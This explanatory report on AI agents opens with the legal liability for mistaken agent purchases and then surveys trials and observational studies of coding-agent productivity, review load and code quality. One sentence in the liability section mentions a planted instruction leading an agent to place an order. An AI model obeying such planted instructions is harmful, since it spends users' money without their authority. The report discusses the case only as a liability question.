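The Amazon ruling does not decide who bears the cost when an agent buys the wrong thing. The judges treated the user as the one accessing the site, but left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for the Assistant's actions.

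If an agent orders 120 lunches instead of 12, the user can't cancel the order merely because a program placed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can make a contract even if no person reviewed what it agreed to. The Act lets people undo some errors they make with a seller's automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. It is unclear whether this covers an error by the buyer's own agent, or whether a confirmation page gives the buyer that chance if only the agent reads it.

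Card protections leave a similar gap. Federal law limits a US cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who lets an agent buy lunch has given it some authority, and the law is unclear on whether that authority extends to 108 extra meals. In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, whether they or their agent made the mistake. This right does not cover food that spoils quickly, such as the lunches.

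Mistaken messages are harder to reverse, because the recipient may already have acted on them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company whose agent emails a customer the wrong price could face a similar claim, though the decision does not bind other courts.

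Whether the user can recover the loss from the agent's maker is less certain. Terms of service usually limit the maker's liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, not the price of an unwanted purchase. If a planted instruction caused the order, the attacker is to blame but may be impossible to find. The user, the agent's maker and the site that displayed the instruction could then each argue that one of the others should have prevented the order.

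Better records would settle some disputes over purchases made by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, creates a signed record of what the user authorised. If an agent ordered 120 lunches when the user had approved 12, the record could prove the discrepancy, but who pays for the other 108 would still depend on a contract or a court ruling.

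## Controlled experiments on developer productivity

A coding agent can finish its part of a task in minutes, but the programmer still has to spend time describing the task, waiting, checking the result and fixing any mistakes. To measure the overall effect, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without an agent.

### What random assignment adds

Programmers who choose to use agents differ from those who don't. They may be more skilled or have work that suits agents, so they might get more done even without one. A programmer who gives the agent the easy tasks and keeps the hard ones will also record faster times with the agent, whether or not it helps. Researchers who only observe these choices have to match users with similar people, as *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does using data on more than 100,000 developers. But they can't match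 people on differences they haven't recorded. Randomised trials assign access to the agent at random, so other differences tend to even out as the trial grows.

Researchers can randomly choose which developers use an agent, or which tasks each developer does with one. In the second design, a developer named Ana might fix some bugs with an agent and others without it. Researchers can then compare Ana with herself, so it matters little if she works twice as fast as a colleague, and the study needs fewer participants. However, Ana has to agree to do about half her tasks without the agent. The tasks can also affect each other, for example if she fixes one bug by hand while an agent works on the next.

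Researchers can assign each developer to use the agent for every task or for none. This can show how developers reorganise their work around the agent, but differences between people make the result less precise, so the trial needs many more participants. Developers who refuse to risk weeks without AI will also not take part.

The first trials tested code completion tools, which suggest code as a programmer types, rather than agents. In GitHub's experiment, 95 developers built a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55% faster, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that such a tool increased completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10 percentage points) in three later company trials with 4,867 developers.

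### METR's early-2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid $150 an hour.

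The developers first listed the bugs and features they wanted to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had fixed the list beforehand, splitting one task into several while using AI couldn't raise the count of finished tasks. Most tasks went through the project's normal review, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer wanted.

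When the developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor had both a chat window and an agent, so the trial tested a mixture of the two.

The researchers measured the change in time:

```
change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1
```

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI tasks, which happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates.

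Almost everyone expected the opposite:

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers misjudged the effect of AI even after hours of using it, but their time estimates were otherwise fairly good. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones.

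### Possible reasons for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' expertise, since they had worked on their projects for an average of five years and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have.

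The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. Their optimism may also have led them to keep using AI on tasks where it didn't help.

The evidence counted against six other explanations for the slowdown, including an unfamiliar editor, outdated models and cheating. Screen recordings of 54 tasks showed only three cases of developers using AI when it wasn't allowed. The evidence for the remaining nine explanations was unclear. For example, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount. Waiting for the AI took 4% of the developers' time.

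Some developers found work with AI less tiring. This could help explain why they thought it was faster, since a task that takes longer but requires less concentration may feel shorter. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible on the screen.

The trial was too small to show how much any one factor contributed. Its result applies to experts working on mature projects they know well, with tools from early 2025. The researchers say it does not rule out large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

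### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again assigned tasks at random but paid only $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February:

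| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", the minus sign again means less time, though it is easy to misread as a slowdown. A two-hour task would take about 98 minutes. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown.

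The returning developers appear to have gone from losing time to saving it. But the +19% covers all 16 original developers, and those who returned may have been more suited to AI, or less attached to it, than those who didn't. The new developers' smaller estimated gain is surprising because the first trial suggested that AI would help more on smaller and newer projects, but the intervals overlap too much to show that the new developers gained less.

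### The direction of each bias

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Such refusals can make a trial underestimate the time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts working time by 40% for 50 developers and by nothing for another 50, so the average saving is 20%. If 25 of those who benefit refuse to join, only 25 of the remaining 75 benefit, and the trial measures an average saving of about 13%. Withheld tasks also lower the measured saving, because the trial loses the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

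Other problems could bias the result in either direction:

| Problem | Effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers abandon long tasks when they can't use AI | Too small, because the longest times without AI are missing |
| Developers count time spent waiting for one agent while they work on something else | Too small, because the same minutes count towards two tasks |
| Supervising an agent slows down a task that the developer is doing by hand | Too large, because the delay counts as time without AI |
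| Developers write more tests and documentation with AI | Too small, if the extra work is useful |
| Developers accept worse code from AI | Too large, because the repairs may come later |

The lower pay probably made refusals more common, although METR attributes them mainly to higher expectations of AI. METR concludes that the measured savings are likely a lower bound, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

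The argument for a lower bound assumes that the people who refused, and the tasks they withheld, would really have gained more from AI. Developers in the first trial expected to save time but didn't. In the second trial, however, developers' predictions seem to have been somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

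TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been about as large as the highest in the data. This raised the estimate to roughly 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, so this is a rough test of how much selection could matter. The saving could still be larger if the missing tasks were unlike any in the trial.

### Perceived speed and perceived value

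People reported much larger gains in a survey published in May 2026. METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about their work between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which corresponds to 67% less time per task.

METR also asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, using three differently worded questions. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build a dashboard in an hour instead of three days. If the dashboard would not have been worth three days' work, its value is much smaller than the time saved suggests.

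The survey and the trials cannot be compared directly because they covered different people and the survey took place when better agents were available. But on one of the value questions, respondents estimated that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. Developers in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

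There are other reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

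### Faster work and weaker understanding

Measures of speed also leave out how well programmers understand the code they end up with. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe with one of two randomly assigned tools. One was an agent that edited their files. The other was a chatbot that could not read their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

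The agent group finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a gap that researchers usually call large.

Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features, including a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent group scored slightly higher, probably because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group scored higher.

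This adjustment is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores. The agent had helped nearly all its users write a good first version, so an agent user and a chatbot user with equally good code might differ in skill. The researchers also adjusted for scores on a 12-question web programming quiz, but such a short quiz measures skill only roughly.

Students who pasted the task description into the agent or automatically accepted its edits understood their code less well. They had chosen to work this way, so the habit may not have caused the lower scores. Students rated their own understanding as weaker but preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

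Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. A newer agent might explain its changes better, or leave students with even less reason to read them. The participants worked for course credit on a small game they would never have to maintain, and nobody had told them that questions would follow. Professionals responsible for a program have more reason to study its code. The study had no group without AI, so it only compares two ways of using AI.

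### Newer randomised trials

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which stops participants from withholding the tasks that suit AI best. In a November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that further trains a language model. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus users reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

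Every participant had AI, so nobody had to give it up. But the experiment compared two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The task also had a clear numerical goal, which many programming tasks lack.

In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a much larger trial that does include people without AI. The one-day experiment was due to take place at an IT company in India in early August. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, Copilot with a weaker Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of weaker and stronger Claude models. Hidden tests score their code on 14 tasks. The company removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so they could not refuse in advance to work without AI.

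The trial also tests whether the form of the request matters. Each participant gets half the tasks as precise specifications and half as interviews in which a non-technical colleague explains what they need. The researchers expect AI to help less with the interview tasks. They excluded tasks that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, so the trial may understate the benefit on routine work. The registration contains the plan but no results.

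These trials measure different things, so their results are hard to combine. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across research on AI coding assistants, with each study typically using five.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) reports a trial with social scientists, who often write code to analyse data. The company randomly assigned 400 researchers who had not been using coding agents to receive two months of free access to Claude Code, its own product. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

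Researchers who had chosen to adopt agents produced more research than those who hadn't. Without the randomised groups, it would have been easy to credit the agents for the whole difference. However, six months is a short time to complete a study, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. The trial also measured the effect of offering access, which is smaller than the effect of use if some people ignore the offer. People in the control group could also use AI, and 28% of them used it to check whether their findings held up under different assumptions, compared with 39% of those who received Claude Code.

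## Output after people adopt agents

Many developers no longer want to work without AI, which is the main reason METR distrusts its latest trial. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying people who have already chosen to use agents. Company and GitHub records cover far more developers than any trial, often over many months of ordinary work. But researchers have to estimate what the same people would have produced without agents.

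### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

In early 2026, Microsoft offered many of its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied how many pull requests engineers merged after they began using one or both.

The researchers took engineers who used an agent in the week of January 5 and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier records to estimate how these engineers' daily output moved with that of colleagues who never used either tool. They then based the prediction on the colleagues' output up to April 29. Holidays and company-wide deadlines affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out.

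Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. At that rate, an engineer who would have merged 25 pull requests merged about 31. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this increase is on top of any gain from the older tools.

As a placebo test, the researchers applied the method as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025. It estimated a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, which is consistent with no effect, as expected. This is good evidence that the method does not produce false gains from earlier differences between the groups. The test can't rule out an event after January that affected only the adopters, such as the launch of a product that many of them worked on.

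A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more days. This method removes the effect of lasting differences in skill between engineers. However, an engineer may use an agent more in a given week because that week has more coding and fewer meetings, so the agent could be responsible for only part of the increase.

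All three authors acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Their comparison of the two tools found a gain of 24.9% in weeks when people used Copilot CLI at all, and 11.4% for Claude Code. The tools were not assigned at random, and Claude Code went first to specific divisions and individuals, so its users may have had different work. The 24.0% figure combines both tools and does not depend on this comparison.

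### From commits to released software

People outside a project usually benefit from new code only after the developers release it. In a May 2026 paper covering more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues measured output at each stage between writing code and releasing it. They compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Non-adopters from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison because some of them were probably using AI privately.

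The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete is code completion, supervised agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
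| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The paper's headline gains of 180% in commits and 30% in releases are the sums in the last column. They add results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to results from a different group who adopted agents in 2025. The release figure excludes any contribution from autonomous agents.

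These percentages overstate the growth in total output because each developer counts equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this could matter, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run on different machines, and found that commits rose by 23% after adoption. Even if timing caused that whole increase, it would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

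The release estimate is less certain. It covers only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. It also varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost zero for GitHub's supervised agent and Codex.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

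The extra apps may be worse, or people may not find them, and the data don't show which explanation is right. App stores also don't include software that companies build for their own staff, which could be valuable if, for example, it saved five accountants an hour a day.

### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. To turn code into a release, for instance, people have to review it, test it and decide whether users need it. If an agent writes more code but people do no more reviewing, the extra code has little effect on releases.

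How much output rises when only one input increases depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, while a high elasticity means one can easily replace the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of about 0.25, so more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

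Suppose AI-assisted output grows by a factor A while human effort stays fixed. With elasticity s and a weight w on the AI-assisted input, the next stage's output grows by this factor:

```
r = (s − 1) / s
growth = (w × A^r + 1 − w)^(1/r)
```

As an illustration, take the elasticity of 0.25 and give the two inputs equal weight, so that r is −3 and w is 0.5:

```
A = 3:        (0.5 × 3^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24
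A unlimited:  (0.5 × 0    + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26
```

Tripling the AI-assisted output raises the final product by about 24%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only about 26%. Beyond that point, the final product grows only as fast as human effort. A team in this position would gain almost nothing from a faster coding agent, but a 10% increase in its capacity to review would raise its final product by 10%.

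The equal weights are only for illustration. The weight that best fits the paper's data is 0.75, and with it, tripling the input raises the output of one stage by 53%. Software passes through several stages, though, and each one reduces the gain further. Starting from the 228% increase in lines of code with autocomplete, the formula gives these gains at the later stages:

| Stage | Model | Measured |
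|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit these same measurements. They also assumed both values are the same at every stage and that human effort stays fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

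For supervised agents, the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests were well above what the model predicts from lines of code alone. This is probably because agents also help at those later stages, for example by running tests and summarising changes. Under the model, a larger share of the gain should reach the final product if agents become reliable enough to take over more of the review.

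### Cursor's early gains

Some gains disappear over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. The number of commits did not clearly increase over the whole period.

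The code also became harder to maintain. Warnings from software that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how difficult the code is to follow rose by 42%. Unlike the gain in speed, these increases lasted. Projects added less code after warnings and complexity had built up, so the early burst of code may have slowed later work.

A simpler explanation is that developers used Cursor less once the novelty wore off. The researchers dated adoption from when a Cursor settings file appeared, which shows that somebody tried the editor but not how long anyone kept using it.

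At Microsoft, where usage logs recorded who used the agents, the gain lasted for the whole study. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools could explain the difference from Cursor. But four months is too short to reveal a slowdown from code that becomes hard to maintain over a year or two.

### Agents in projects that already use AI

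A team that already has AI in its editor may gain less from an autonomous agent. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, tested this by separating projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that had previously used an AI IDE, meaning a code editor with built-in AI such as Cursor:

| Average change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | AI IDE came first (117 projects) |
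|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects sped up only if they had no earlier AI tool, but the code became more complex either way. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the benefits of adding more AI diminish, while the added complexity remains.

The second group is small, and its 3% gain in commits is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. Its projects were also more popular and received more pull requests, so reviewers' capacity may have limited the gain. Complexity in this group was already unusually high two months before adoption, so the agent can't have caused all of the difference.

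By contrast, Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their editors for years and still merged more pull requests with command-line agents. Agents can therefore help developers who already use an AI editor, at least with 2026 tools in a large software company.

### Review under a doubling target

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They could use Cursor, and later Claude Code, without a spending limit.

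By the tenth month, output per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier level. Output changed little when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further with continued use. Compared with colleagues in the same months, developers who used AI reached about 1.5 times their earlier output.

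The rest of the increase reached everyone at around the same time. AI could have caused it, for instance through automated reviewers or better models, but so could other changes at the company. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two alternative methods gave average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, and neither result clearly ruled out chance. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use, but their results show how much the estimate depends on the comparison.

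The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is evidence that developers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra work put pressure on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The company responded by automating much of the review:

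| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers later reverted (undid) about the same share of changes as before. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the revert rate is a poor measure of slower damage. Reviewers also learn how a program works by reading changes to it, and at this company they were reading fewer changes closely.

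AI spending grew faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose from $42 to $856, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The number of merged pull requests did not reflect this cost or the change in how people reviewed code.

### What happens to the code after 90 days

For a direct look at quality, Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed agents' merged pull requests for 90 days. The full set contained 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, including 4,027 written by people in projects that also used agents. These are the shares that developers reverted:

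| Author of the pull request | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than human code. Agents' pull requests were less likely to contain a pattern that suggests a security weakness, such as a password written into the code (2.9%, compared with 4.6% for people). Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so there was more code in which such a pattern could appear.

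Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they gave Codex short, clearly described tasks and kept the difficult ones for themselves, its low revert rate would partly reflect the choice of tasks. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages attached to later changes in the same file. This method misses bad code that a developer rewrites without saying so in the message, and it could mistakenly count the reversal of someone else's change to that file.

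The results are compatible with the rise in complexity that the two studies of open-source projects found. A change can work well enough that nobody reverts it and still make the program harder to understand. The difficulty would appear when somebody next has to change the code, which may be long after 90 days. All five products have also changed a lot since July 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to which one to choose now.

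### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things, so a company that reports lines of code and an economist who reports releases could both be right about the same team. In the GitHub study, supervised agents raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%, although the release figure covers far fewer developers.

Studies also differ in what they compare agents with. METR's trials compared AI with no AI, while the Microsoft study compared command-line agents with the AI tools that engineers already had. An agent that improves only slightly on good existing tools may still be much better than having no AI tools.

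The age of the code matters too. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. METR's early trial, which found a slowdown, used large projects that the developers knew well. He, Agarwal and colleagues add that a short study may measure only the small gain at adoption and miss the larger gain after months of use. The Cursor study found the opposite pattern, so a short study can either understate or overstate the long-term gain.

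In all these studies of working developers, people or projects chose when to adopt the tools, so differences between them that existed before adoption could explain part of the gains. The studies consistently found increases, so agents probably raised the amount of code people produced, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

Companies usually report their own output without even this kind of comparison. When a company says that AI writes most of its code, or that its engineers merge twice as many changes, it is reporting activity. Token use is an even less direct measure of useful output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which measures computing use. To judge the benefit, a reader would also need to know what the company would have produced anyway, how much of the work reached users, and how much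 effort it took to review and maintain.

### Browser and office agents

Programming is unusually easy to study because developers' tools record every commit, pull request and release. Office work has no such common unit of output, since a single day might include answering a customer, reconciling two accounts and persuading a colleague to move a deadline. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, the field where AI has advanced furthest.

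Usage data show whether people want browser and office agents, but not whether those agents help them get more done. Someone may use an agent every day to produce summaries that nobody would otherwise have written. The number of users or completed tasks can therefore rise even if agents save little or no time.

People's estimates of how much time they save are more direct evidence, but they are unreliable even for programming. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving half an hour at most, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of time saved. A review of research on coding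 assistants by Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund found that results based on people's perceptions were more positive than objective measurements.

Experiments provide stronger evidence, but most of those on office work tested chatbots and autocomplete, which leave the person to operate the software. Demirer and colleagues list studies, mainly of these tools, in customer support, law, consulting, writing and programming, and most found gains of 15% to 50%. Anthropic's trial with social scientists did test an agent, but one that works mainly through code. High scores on office benchmarks show that an agent can finish a prepared task, but they don't measure whether an employee who has the agent gets more done.

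None of these studies is a randomised trial of browser or office agents in everyday work. Such a trial could give the agents to a random half of the employees who process expense claims, then compare how many correct claims each group completes per hour. The hours would have to include time spent writing instructions, checking the forms and repairing mistakes.

Time spent checking an agent's work can remove much of the benefit. Suppose an employee takes 30 minutes to file an expense claim, spending 10 filling in the form and 20 finding receipts and asking colleagues about them. An agent that fills in the form saves at most a third of the time. If the employee then needs 5 minutes to check the agent's work, the saving falls to at most a sixth, however fast the agent is.
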